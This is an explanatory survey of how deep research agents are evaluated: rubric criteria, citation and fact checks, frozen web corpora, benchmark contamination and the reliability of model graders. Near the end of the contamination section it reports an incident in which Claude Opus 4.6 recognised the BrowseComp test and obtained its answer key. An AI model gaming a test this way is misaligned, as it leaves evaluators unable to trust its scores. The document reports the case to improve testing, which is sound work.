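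Most guidelines advise against overlapping criteria. *ResearcherBench* (2025), a test about AI research, requires that a grader be able to check each criterion independently. For *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a consultant with more than 15 years' experience reviewed the general criteria to make sure they didn't overlap and together covered everything important. But overlap is hard to eliminate. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) says its grading dimensions can't be fully separated in practice, and tells evaluators to consider one at a time.

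Limiting the damage in the scoring is more reliable. Wang and colleagues average the small checks within each question before combining the questions, so extra checks don't give a question more weight. DRBench Pro's equal weighting of branches has a similar effect on breadth. If the haemophilia rubric averaged its two durability criteria and gave the result a weight of 3, the extra criterion would no longer change the order.

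### Criteria that are too vague

A report can meet a criterion such as "discusses how long the effect lasts" with a wrong answer. It could wrongly claim that the benefit lasts longer in haemophilia A than in haemophilia B, and a grader that doesn't know the subject would mark the criterion as met. Li and colleagues avoid this by putting the expected content into the criterion. They prefer "stated that labor loss in small cities is due to job-structure mismatch" to "gave reasons for labor loss". The grader can then compare the report with the criterion without already knowing the answer. This may be one reason agents score lower on Li and colleagues' test than on ResearchRubrics.

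Sharma and colleagues tested how the wording of criteria affects grading. When criteria included a few short examples of what would count, the grader's agreement with people on Gemini's reports rose from 0.73 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. When a language model expanded the criteria with more explanation and examples, agreement fell to 0.56. The researchers suggest that the model's additions changed what the criteria meant.

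General rules cause even more disagreement. In the RubricAtlas study, two model graders agreed fairly well on specific checks, with an agreement score of 0.71, where 0 is chance. The median score was 0.16 for general rules about flawed arguments, which left the graders to decide what counts as "overstated". Vagueness is probably not the only cause, because the general rules also covered less common faults and one grader reasoned less when applying them.

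A precise criterion can be too narrow. For the Hemgenix trial, the criterion "states that bleeding fell by about 90%" would fail a report that gives the 63% figure for the whole period and explains it properly. Only an author who knows about both figures could write a better criterion, such as "gives either the 90% or the 63% reduction and states which period it covers", which would accept a good report with either figure and still reject a made-up number.

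### Facts that change after the rubric is written

A rubric that contains facts can go out of date like any other answer key, and negative weights make the problem worse. For example, a rubric written in late March 2026, when Hemgenix was out of stock, might give 5 points for saying that the product is unavailable, subtract 4 for saying that new patients can get it, and give another 5 for other content. Limited supplies returned in April. In May, an accurate report that earns all 5 points for other content would score (5 − 4) ÷ 10, or 0.1, while an outdated report that also earns those 5 points would score 1.0.

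To prevent this, Li and colleagues require tasks on fast-moving subjects to state the period the report should cover. Adding "as of 31 March 2026" to the haemophilia task keeps the criterion about Hemgenix correct. But the task then no longer tests whether an agent can find the current situation, and the agent has to ignore newer information that a real user would want.

Wang and colleagues' criteria specify what a report should analyse, but contain no names, dates or conclusions. Similarly, a haemophilia rubric could include the criterion "states whether each product is currently available and gives the date of the source". That criterion would still work in 2028. However, a report could meet it with the wrong answer, so the grader also has to check the claim against its source.

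## How are a report's facts and citations checked without a reference answer?

Deep research reports cite web pages for many of their claims, so the easiest way to check a claim is to open the cited page and see whether it supports the claim.

Du and colleagues built a check of this kind, called FACT, into DeepResearch Bench. It runs separately from RACE, their comparison with a reference report, and has five steps:

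1. A model splits the report into statements and pairs each one with the web address cited for it.
2. The model removes repeats, so that two statements of the same fact with the same address count once.
3. A program fetches the text of each page.
4. The model decides whether the text contains enough evidence for the statement.
5. A program counts the results.

The count gives two numbers for each report:

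citation accuracy = supported pairs ÷ all pairs

effective citations = number of supported pairs

Both are then averaged over all the tasks, and a report with no citations gets an accuracy of zero.

The splitting in step 1 affects the result. "Beqvez won approval in April 2024 at a list price of $3.5 million" contains two claims. If the cited page gives only the date, a grader that splits the sentence counts one success and one failure, while a grader that checks the whole sentence counts one failure. Splitting can also go wrong, for example by producing "it won approval in April 2024" without identifying "it".

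These were the results for four deep research products in April and May 2025:

| Product | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Dividing the second number by the first gives roughly 137 citations in a typical Gemini report, of which about 25 failed. A typical Perplexity report had about 35, of which 3 or 4 failed. The Gemini report therefore had far more supported facts but also far more bad citations. Counting supported facts can also reward padding, since a trivial fact with a good citation adds as much to the count as an important one.

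A cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged support. On 100 pairs that people had also labelled, it agreed with 96% of their "support" verdicts and 92% of their "not support" verdicts. If those rates hold in general, the grader's mistakes would make an agent with a true citation accuracy of 80% score about 78%. Researchers still use both measures, for example in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026).

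### A false report with perfect citations

A claim can be false even when the cited page supports it, so a grader needs to check four things separately: whether the claim has a citation, whether the cited page supports it, whether the page is reliable, and whether the claim is true.

Suppose someone asks in August 2026 whether a new US patient can get gene therapy for haemophilia, and an agent replies with a report of four sentences:

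| Sentence in the report | Cited page | Page supports it? | Page reliable? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer has dropped Beqvez. | AABB's report from February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roctavian is no longer sold in the US. | The National Bleeding Disorders Foundation's report on the withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hemgenix is out of stock worldwide. | The foundation's notice from March 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
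| A new US patient therefore cannot get gene therapy for haemophilia. | None | – | – | No |

FACT would give this report a citation accuracy of 100%, even though the Hemgenix notice went out of date when supplies returned in April. The conclusion is the only sentence the user really needs, but FACT would not check it because it has no citation.

A citation can also fail even though the claim has a real source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a report that put a $1 billion investment by the accounting firm PwC at about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The percentage wasn't on the cited page but came from other documents that the agent had read and not cited. A citation check would correctly fail the sentence, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent had made the figure up.

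### Claims without a citation

An agent can raise its citation accuracy by citing only its safest claims. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) therefore separately measures whether factual claims have citations at all. Its 100 tasks require current information. Model graders start each report at 100 and deduct points for each claim with a missing or misplaced citation. OpenAI's o3 deep research scored 30.9, although it scored 85.0 for covering what the task asked for. The best score, 81.4, went to an open-source agent that the researchers had modified to cite more carefully. Because graders deduct points for each fault rather than calculating the percentage of claims cited, a long report has more chances to lose points.

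Wang and colleagues check whether the cited pages support a report's claims. They group claims that share a link so that the grader fetches each page only once. The grader first tests whether the link opens, then reads the start of the page to see whether it is on the right subject, and only then checks the claims. The team tested three leading agents on two kinds of task. GPT-5 did best on broad information searches, with 19.2 errors per report. On market analysis, Open Deep Research averaged 91.9 errors, including 68.4 cases where a page didn't support the claim.

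Those counts are alarming but hard to compare because the results don't include the total number of citations. The counting rule is also strict. If a claim has five citations, each cited page that doesn't support it adds an error. A sentence comparing the prices of two drugs might cite one page for each price, and a strict grader could count two errors even though the pages together prove the claim.

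Many uncited sentences do have a source, because writers don't repeat a citation in every sentence. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, recover these sources by working out which earlier sentences a claim depends on:

pages to check = the sentence's own citations + the citations of the earlier sentences it depends on

In their example, a report cites a page for the claim that multi-junction solar cells have reached efficiencies above 45% in laboratories. The next sentence attributes this to layers of different semiconductor materials but has no citation, so the grader checks it against the same page. The grader also uses that page to check a sentence in the next paragraph about needing less land for solar farms. The page must still support each of these claims.

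The example also claims that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. No earlier citation relates to this claim, so the grader classes it as having no source and doesn't verify it. DEER measures missing evidence separately, but nobody checks whether the claim is true. DEER's "claim factuality" score also depends on the pages that the report cited, so the false Hemgenix sentence would pass.

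Each stage adds some error. In tests against human annotations, the settings that Han and colleagues chose found about 91% of the claims, separated checkable claims from the rest with an F1 of 79%, and judged whether claims were supported with an F1 of 87%. OpenAI's deep research scored highest for information integrity, at 6.97 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.5 with ordinary web search was close behind at 6.92, and Claude's deep research mode scored 5.96.

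### Looking for evidence outside the report

To find out whether a claim is true, the grader has to search for evidence itself. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent built on GPT-5-mini to do this. The agent divides a report into sections and extracts cited and uncited statements about things like numbers, dates, events and people. It then searches the web and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. The score is the share of all extracted statements that are labeled right.

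The team checked 100 reports from each of nine products. The table shows the average counts for five of those products. The last column is calculated from the published figures and leaves out the unknown statements.

| Product | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Share right | Share right without unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82% | 96% |
| Gemini | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 77% | 94% |
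| OpenAI | 46.0 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76% | 93% |
| Claude | 57.3 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 61% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 59% | 80% |

Perplexity had the best citation accuracy of the four products in the FACT table, but the lowest share of correct statements among the nine products here. The tasks were different and the reports were collected months apart, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they are a good reason not to substitute one measure for the other.

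Most of the statements that lost marks were unknown rather than wrong. An unknown statement may be invented, or it may be a true fact from a page that the grader's search engine didn't find. The score counts both as failures, so an agent that is good at finding obscure information can lose marks for true statements.

Four experts labelled 80 statements and agreed with the automatic grader on 73%. Another expert, with help from GPT-5.2, then rechecked 20 disagreements and agreed with the grader on 70% of them. That suggests some of the experts' labels were wrong, but GPT-5.2 comes from the same company as the grader's model, so the second check wasn't fully independent.

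### DREAM and its controlled tests

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a grader needs much the same tools as the agent it grades. A model without search can judge whether a report is fluent and well organised, but it may miss an error about a law that changed last month.

Their fact check takes the 30 most important claims in a report and searches for evidence on each, leaving the claimed answer out of the search terms. For example, to check a claim that inflation fell to 2%, the grader searches for "current inflation rate", because a search for the 2% figure would tend to return pages that support it. The grader then collects supporting and opposing passages separately before reaching a verdict.

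Unlike DeepResearchEval, DREAM leaves unverifiable claims out of the score. If a report has 10 right claims, 1 wrong one and 19 that the grader can't verify, DeepResearchEval's formula gives 33% and DREAM's gives 91%. Neither formula is obviously correct, because DeepResearchEval's lowers the score for true claims that are hard to verify, while DREAM's lets an agent fill a report with claims that nobody can check without losing points.

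The team tested DREAM by damaging reports or claims in known ways and checking which scores fell. For the first test, they wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim, and gave every claim a page that supported it. One false claim was that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles. As the team replaced more true claims with false ones, FACT's citation accuracy stayed at about 100%, while DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims.

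FACT's result follows from its design, since every page did support its claim. DREAM's result is encouraging, but most of the false claims were familiar myths that many web pages debunk, such as a flat Earth and a staged Moon landing. A wrong sales figure for a small company would be a much harder test. At least one pair was also less clear-cut, because its two figures measure different things. The false version put illegal activity at about 46% of bitcoin transactions, and the true version put it at less than 1% of cryptocurrency transaction volume.

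The second test was about outdated information. An agent wrote three reports on each of 20 fast-changing subjects: one with current information from December 2025, one limited to information available before January 2025, and one limited to information available before January 2024. DREAM's grader researched each question first and turned the key facts into a checklist. For a question about TikTok's legal status in the US, DeepResearch Bench's criteria included stating the deadline to sell the company's US business, while DREAM's checklist specified 23 January 2026. A report with an old deadline could therefore meet DeepResearch Bench's criteria but not DREAM's.

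| Information available to the agent | DREAM's coverage of key facts | RACE's comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2025 | 79.4 | 50.0 |
| Up to January 2025 | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| Up to January 2024 | 22.3 | 44.8 |

RACE's scores didn't reflect the missing year at all. DREAM's did on average, but on two of the 20 subjects the January 2025 report scored higher than the current one. Like any rubric that contains facts, the checklist goes out of date, and it includes any errors from the grader's own research.

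For the third test, the team took ten questions and produced a sound report and a flawed one for each. The flawed versions were just as fluent but had circular arguments, unsupported claims about causes or selective evidence. DREAM's reasoning score was about 40% lower for the flawed reports. RACE's score was about 9% lower, and it scored several of the flawed reports higher than the sound ones. The test used only ten pairs, and the team planted the faults, so it doesn't show how often DREAM would catch a mistake that an agent made by accident.

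Ben Avraham and colleagues also used DREAM to compare three open-source agents. LangChain's agent had the highest citation score, 15.9 out of 100, and the lowest factuality score, 44.6. The Smolagents agent had the highest factuality score, 58.2, but a citation score of only 4.8, mainly because it rarely cited anything.

### What these checks miss

Even a perfect fact check wouldn't catch an omission. In the haemophilia report, changing the third sentence to "Hemgenix went out of stock in March 2026" would make all three cited claims true. The reader would still get the wrong answer, because the report leaves out that supplies returned in April. A checklist like DREAM's could catch this, but only if the grader's own research found the missing fact.

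Scoring reports by the share of their claims that are correct can encourage omissions, because an agent can protect its percentage by leaving out anything it isn't sure of. In DeepResearchEval, DeepSeek's reports had nearly the same share of right statements as Gemini's, 76.4% against 76.6%, but DeepSeek made only 25 statements per report and Gemini made 87.

Source choice is hard to grade because reliability depends on the claim. DREAM has a model rate each website from 1 to 10 and averages the ratings. But the foundation's outdated notice about Hemgenix is on the same site as its current news, so both get the same rating. A report on a drug could also rely entirely on the manufacturer's press releases and give too favourable a picture, even if every claim were accurate.

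A grader that checks claims one at a time can miss faulty inferences. Suppose that, in separate trials, one drug cut bleeding by 90% and another cut it by 70%. Both figures may be right, but it doesn't follow that the first drug works better, since the patients in the two trials may have been different. DREAM's reasoning check is meant to catch such errors, and DEER has a rubric for them.

Finally, some pages won't open because the link is dead or invented, or because the page is behind a paywall or blocks automated visitors. *LiveResearchBench* counts an inaccessible link as an error, whereas DREAM excludes citations it can't verify when measuring whether cited pages support a report's claims. An agent that cites a paywalled journal article could therefore lose marks in the first test but not in the second. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research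 Agents* (2026) treats addresses that don't exist as a separate kind of failure, which is sensible because an invented source is much worse than one that needs a subscription.

### Checking every claim or a sample

Comparing a claim with a page that the report already cites is cheap. Han and colleagues initially paid $12.84 per thousand claims. Checking up to 20 claims against the same page at once reduced this to $3.46. Giving the model only the relevant passages reduced it to $0.95, but lowered the F1 from about 92% to 87%. Their full evaluation, including the rubric, costs between $0.50 and $1 per report.

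Establishing whether a claim is true costs far more. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a checker that searches the wider literature and reads whole documents. It was right about 83.4% of claims at $1.16 each. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 each but lowered the accuracy to 76.3%. For a report with 200 claims, the options would be:

| Method | Cost per report | Checker's accuracy |
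|---|---|---|
| All 200 claims, one at a time | $232 | 83.4% |
| All 200 claims, in groups of ten | $42 | 76.3% |
| A random 40 claims, one at a time | $46 | 83.4% |

Checking a report's claims is difficult and slow even for experts. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check 40 claims per report in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. About four in five of those claims were false, so rejecting them all would have scored about 80%. The specialists' accuracy reached 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI checkers. Building the test, with 944 claims from 20 reports, took more than 400 hours of expert time.

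Whether checking a sample of claims is enough depends on what the developer wants to know. If 80% of a report's 200 claims are true, a random sample of 40 will usually give an estimate within 11 percentage points of the true figure. This is too imprecise to judge one report, but over 100 such reports the sampling error in the average shrinks to about one point, which is enough for most comparisons between agents. The error from the checker's mistakes doesn't shrink in the same way, because a checker that tends to reject obscure but true claims will do so in every report. For comparing agents, it makes more sense to check 40 claims carefully than to check all 200 in groups for about the same money.

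A sample is much worse at protecting the reader of a particular report. It misses any given false claim 80% of the time, and if there are three, it misses all of them about half the time. DREAM deals with this by choosing the most important claims to check, and DeepFact also favours those most likely to be wrong. That should catch more of the serious errors, but the share of errors among the chosen claims is no longer a fair estimate for the whole report.

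## How can a test stay valid when the web changes and its answers leak?

A browsing agent's score can change from one month to the next even if nobody changes the agent, because web pages and search engines change. This makes scores from different times hard to compare. People also copy published test questions and answers onto pages that the agent can find. The agent may then look up an answer it should have worked out, which makes its score too high.

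### How quickly search results change

*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) ran the same searches twice, about two months apart, and measured overlap as the share of all distinct links that appeared both times. Ordinary search results overlapped most, at 45%, which is about six shared links between two lists of ten. The topics in the results changed much less, so an agent could often have reached the same facts through different pages.

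*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) repeated tool calls recorded in 246 agent runs that used live services such as databases and search tools. Only 33% of the completed calls gave an identical result. For software development tools, 90% did, compared with 19% to 25% for searches of scholarly and government sources. Scores on a medical or policy test would therefore probably drift faster than those on a programming test.

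Some precautions are simple. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends running all the agents in a comparison within a short period and saving the raw search results. *VistaHop* (2026) puts a date in any question whose answer might change. The date keeps the answer key correct, but the page an agent needs may still disappear or drop down the search results. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises to check by hand the 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that depend on website data. It also archives each old version of its test so that people can still interpret scores from that version.

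These steps don't let a developer test a new agent in December under the same conditions as an old one in June. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of scientific safety risks, gets closer by excluding pages published after 15 April 2026 and storing the result of every search its grader makes, so that repeating a search gives the same result. Storing results works less well for the agent's own searches, because an agent rarely words a query the same way twice and any new query goes to the live search engine. A test maker can give every agent the same web only by saving the pages themselves.

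### BrowseComp-Plus and its saved pages

A frozen corpus is a fixed collection of saved pages that every agent searches instead of the live web. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen and colleagues built one around BrowseComp's inverted questions. BrowseComp comes with answers but no supporting pages, so they first had to find the evidence:

1. OpenAI's o3 received each question with its answer and searched for pages that supported every clue.
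2. A program downloaded those pages.
3. Fourteen university students checked that the pages supported each clue and were enough to answer the whole question. If evidence was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

The students' work took more than 400 hours, and about a third of the questions didn't make it through:

| Reason for losing questions | Lost | Left |
|---|---|---|
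| Starting total | – | 1,266 |
| o3 gave no usable evidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| At least one page wouldn't download | 137 | 1,005 |
| Evidence failed the human check, or the question had another problem | 175 | 830 |

A third of BrowseComp's questions dropped out, but their answers may still be correct. Some dropped out because o3 formatted its output badly or invented a web address. Others may have had good evidence on a page that blocked automated downloads. At the human check, the most common problem was that the students couldn't find enough evidence in a reasonable time. Chen and colleagues also removed 42 questions that required distances from Google Maps, which agents can't look up in a collection of documents.

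Some of the dropped questions were faulty. Thirteen had ambiguous answers or more than one valid answer, and another treated an author and an actor with the same name as one person. But Chen and colleagues don't report how many answers were wrong, so the number of dropped questions can't be used as an error rate.

The 830 remaining questions probably also differ from the full set. Each one has evidence that o3 or a student could find when they already had the answer, which favours well-documented subjects. A score on BrowseComp-Plus therefore isn't directly comparable with one on BrowseComp.

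Chen and colleagues also added distracting pages. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and a program saved pages from up to 100 Google results for each query. The final corpus has 100,195 documents. To check that the corpus contains enough evidence, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting pages for each question, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. People then checked the questions it got wrong and found that the supporting pages for those were also sufficient.

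### Separating the model from its search engine

With the pages fixed, a developer can change only the search component and see what happens. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that compares meanings. These are some of their results from 2025:

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
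|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |

Better search raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points, even though the agent made slightly fewer searches. It also changed how the models ranked. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 when both used BM25 but lost when both used the neural search model. o3 with good search also beat GPT-5 with poor search. Commercial agents on the live web usually come with their own search tools, so a difference in accuracy between two products may have little to do with their language models.

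The real web is far larger than 100,195 documents. To test whether size matters, Chen and colleagues expanded the corpus to almost 9.8 million and retested two weaker models. The neural search tool still gave better results than BM25, but for one model, Qwen3-32B, its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. A small corpus may therefore rank search tools correctly but exaggerate the difference between them.

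Newer test sets have many more documents but fewer questions. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on BrowseComp-Plus and two of these newer sets, one with 232 questions and 6 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 57 questions and 553 million documents. For an agent that gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way on the 57-question set, compared with about 3 points on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions.

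### FutureSearch's partly frozen web

FutureSearch, a company that does AI-assisted research for clients, built a test called Deep Research Bench. It is separate from DeepResearch Bench, which grades reports against a reference. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes 89 tasks, such as finding a reliable figure, judging a claim or compiling a dataset. About 40% of the tasks came from client work.

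The agents search saved pages through a system called RetroSearch:

1. The agent sends a query, and RetroSearch runs it on Google.
2. RetroSearch removes every result for which it has no saved copy, either in its own database or in a public web archive.
3. A language model writes a new preview for each remaining result from the saved page.
4. The agent sees what looks like a normal page of Google results, but each link opens a saved page.

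FutureSearch collected these pages in advance by running many related searches for each task. A typical claim-checking task has about 10,000 saved pages, and a typical evidence-gathering task has about 111,000.

RetroSearch freezes the pages but still uses Google's current search results. If a useful page drops out of those results, an agent may no longer find it even though RetroSearch has a copy. Bosse and colleagues mention that Google's current ordering could influence agents but assume the effect is small. The effect will probably grow as the saved pages get older.

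Eleven models were tested on both the live web and RetroSearch's saved pages. Nine scored lower on the saved pages, and the average score fell from 0.39 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking was broadly similar, with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the top both times. But Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from fourth place on the live web to a tie for first on the saved pages, so RetroSearch is better for separating strong agents from weak ones than for ranking the leaders.

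A missing page can make a task harder if it contains the answer, since every agent is then likely to fail, or easier if it is misleading, since agents then have fewer chances to go wrong. Bosse and colleagues consider the second problem harder to prevent, because a test maker can predict the route to the right answer but not the many routes to wrong ones. DR Tulu 2's simulated search has a similar limit, since it relies on predicting what agents will look for.

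A saved copy of the web also leaves out the blocking that agents face in normal use. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that many sites try to block automated visitors and will probably get stricter. Blocking makes live tests unreliable, but an agent that copes well with blocked pages is more useful than one that gives up.

Commercial research products use their own search tools, so FutureSearch couldn't connect them to RetroSearch and had to test them on the live web. It used only 66 of the tasks for this because the others required blocking pages that gave away the answer.

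### Checking answers on the live web

Saved pages are a poor fit for some requests. Someone looking for a flat needs one that is available now, and several might be suitable. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the criteria for success in advance but not the answer. Its 77 tasks include shopping, travel planning and research, and average 7.6 criteria each.

One task asks for one to three rental properties within certain cost limits. An agent can choose any properties that meet the criteria. Huang and colleagues check each criterion in one of three ways:

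- **Direct tests.** A program checks anything it can settle from the answer alone, such as whether the agent added up the monthly costs correctly and stayed under the limit.
- **Source checks.** A model opens the web pages that the agent cited and checks whether they currently support its claims, such as the rent and the date a property becomes available.
- **Rubric scores.** A model scores each part of the answer from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, 3 or 5. It also sees the findings from the direct tests and source checks.

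An answer passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 54.5% of the tasks.

The source checks use the live web, so an unchanged answer's score can fall over time. Huang and colleagues saved one agent's answers to all 77 tasks and graded them three times. The average score was 69.0% at first, 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30 days. Random variation in the grader is unlikely to explain this, because five repeated gradings of another set of answers differed by less than one point. Prices and availability had presumably changed, although some pages may have stopped loading.

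When three agents repeated the tasks 30 days later and their new answers were graded promptly, there was no general decline in scores and the ranking stayed the same. So live tests can give stable comparisons if every agent's answers are equally fresh when graded. If a developer grades one agent's answers immediately and another's a month later, the second agent could score several points lower just because of the delay.

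The source checks catch an outdated claim only if the cited page has changed. A rental listing will usually show a new price or disappear, but an old news page, such as the notice about the Hemgenix shortage, will still support a claim that is no longer true.

### When the agent finds the answer online

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data or on pages the agent can find. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides leaks during searches into three kinds: search results that include a site associated with the test, pages that contain the question or the passage it came from, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

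One study tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent on six sets of medical questions. Leaks are especially severe for medical exam questions because students and exam preparation sites copy the questions widely. On MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the agent found a page with the answer for about 24% of the questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the rest.

If the agent had also got 85% of the leaked questions right without the leak, its overall score would have been two or three points lower. This estimate is rough because the leaked questions may have been easier or harder than the others. Wang and colleagues put the score inflation from leaks at up to 4% across the tests they studied.

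Finding a leaked answer doesn't always change the result. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical set. Gemini got 97 right without web search and 99 with it, so the leaks can't have added much to its score, but they do make this test a very poor measure of Gemini's research ability.

Companies have had to correct published BrowseComp scores because of leaks. After Anthropic improved its leak detection, it found three more affected answers in the best single-agent run of its model Claude Opus 4.6. It marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

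In a separate test with several agents working together, Anthropic found 11 affected answers. This time it blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. Anthropic did the same with another 11 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still got five right. Rerunning the questions is fairer than marking them all wrong, because an agent that finds a leaked answer might have solved the question without it.

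An agent can obtain a test's answers deliberately as well as by accident. According to an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp and obtained the answer key.

### How test makers try to prevent leaks

Test makers often add a canary string, a unique random code, to every file in a test. Developers can then remove any page with that code from their training data. They can also check whether a model can reproduce the code, which would suggest that it trained on the test. But canary strings don't help when someone copies a question without the code, and they don't stop an agent from opening a leaked page during a search unless its tools also check for the code.

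Encrypting the published answers keeps them out of ordinary search results. But researchers have to decrypt them to run the test, and one decrypted copy posted online undoes the protection.

A blocklist stops an agent from opening certain pages. About a quarter of FutureSearch's tasks need one, because they ask the agent to reproduce published research. Blocklists fail when the answer appears on a site that isn't on the list. They can also block too much, since a page about a test doesn't necessarily contain its answers. In four of the six sets in Wang and colleagues' study, the agent scored higher on questions where its search results included a suspicious address, but in the other two it scored lower on such questions.

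For this reason, Wang and colleagues also had a model read the pages the agent opened and look for the answer. On one set of questions, the model found 83% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. This kind of check requires a record of the agent's searches and the pages it read, which many commercial products don't provide.

Agents can also create new leaks while taking a test. Anthropic found that some commercial websites, including online stores, automatically turn search queries into permanent public pages. If an agent searches one of these sites for part of a test question, the query may become a page that another agent finds later. The page can reveal how the earlier agent broke the question down or which answers it was considering, even if the page doesn't contain the correct answer. Every run can add more pages, so a blocklist is soon out of date. A fully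 frozen corpus avoids this problem because the queries never reach outside websites.

Keeping the test private protects it better. FutureSearch, for instance, published only eight of its tasks. But outsiders can't check an answer key they can't see, and researchers found several of BrowseComp's errors because its questions were available to them. A private question also becomes less private when a developer sends it to another company's agent, which may pass parts of it to a search engine.

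None of these measures removes what a model already knows, and some models can answer BrowseComp questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* gave six models a search tool but removed all the supporting pages from BrowseComp-Plus. The models averaged 6%, compared with 26% when they couldn't search. Searching through unhelpful pages apparently led them to abandon correct answers they could have given from memory.

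The alternative is to keep writing new questions. Each of LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the test was made. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, nine of the 11 models tested scored at least 27 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both tests, 31% and 30%, so the new questions don't seem harder to research.

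The ranking changed as well. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 68.0% to 51.4% on BrowseComp but lost 33.9% to 37.6% on the new questions. This suggests some of GLM 5.1's earlier lead came from knowledge it already had. But once developers train models on data from those 90 days, the models may know the answers to the new questions too, and someone has to write another set.

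## How far can a model be trusted as the grader?

A language model usually marks the answers, whether a test uses saved pages or newly written questions. How often it makes mistakes depends on what it has to judge. Deciding whether "2012" matches the answer key is much easier than deciding whether a report explains something properly, and choosing the better of two long reports is harder still.

### Matching a short answer

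For a short answer, the grader gets the question, the stored answer and the agent's reply, and decides whether the two answers match. This doesn't require knowledge of the subject, but the grader can still make mistakes.

Aliases, such as a drug's scientific name, cause some grading errors. A grader that tolerates small differences in names can also be too lenient, and might accept a father's name when the key has his son's. The easiest fix is to store acceptable variants with the key, so the grader doesn't have to infer them.

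Numeric answers need a stated tolerance. If the key has 100 kilometres, an answer of 62 miles is the same distance after rounding, but 60 miles could be a rough conversion or a mistake. A rule such as "within 1%" accepts 62 and rejects 60, and a program can convert the units and apply the rule.

Hedged answers are harder to grade. "The film came out in 2012, although one site gives 2011" commits to an answer, while "2011 or 2012" doesn't. A grader that only checks whether the right year appears in the reply will pass both. Test makers can avoid this by requiring one final answer on a separate line and grading only that line.

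The grader may also know the answer itself. If the key is wrong, the grader might pass a correct answer anyway, which makes the score depend on what the grader happens to know.

### Three measures of agreement

The usual way to check a grader is to have people mark some of the same items and compare the results. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that the model and the people mark the same way. It can be very misleading when one mark is much more common than the other.

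Suppose a person marks 100 criteria and finds 90 met and 10 not met. A useless grader that marks everything "met" has a raw agreement of 90%. A second grader correctly marks 84 of the 90 met criteria and 8 of the 10 unmet ones, but its raw agreement is only slightly higher, at 92%.

F1 separates them better. It is calculated as it is for lists, with the person's marks as the key. For the mark "not met", precision is the fraction of the grader's "not met" marks that the person also gave, and recall is the fraction of the person's "not met" marks that the grader also gave. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each mark, so the rare mark counts as much as the common one.

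Cohen's kappa instead subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each marker gives each mark. The second grader marks 86 criteria as met, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.14, or 0.788. Its kappa is (0.92 − 0.788) ÷ (1 − 0.788), or 0.62.

| Grader | Raw agreement | Macro F1 | Cohen's kappa |
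|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything "met" | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |
| Recognises most criteria of both kinds | 92% | 0.81 | 0.62 |

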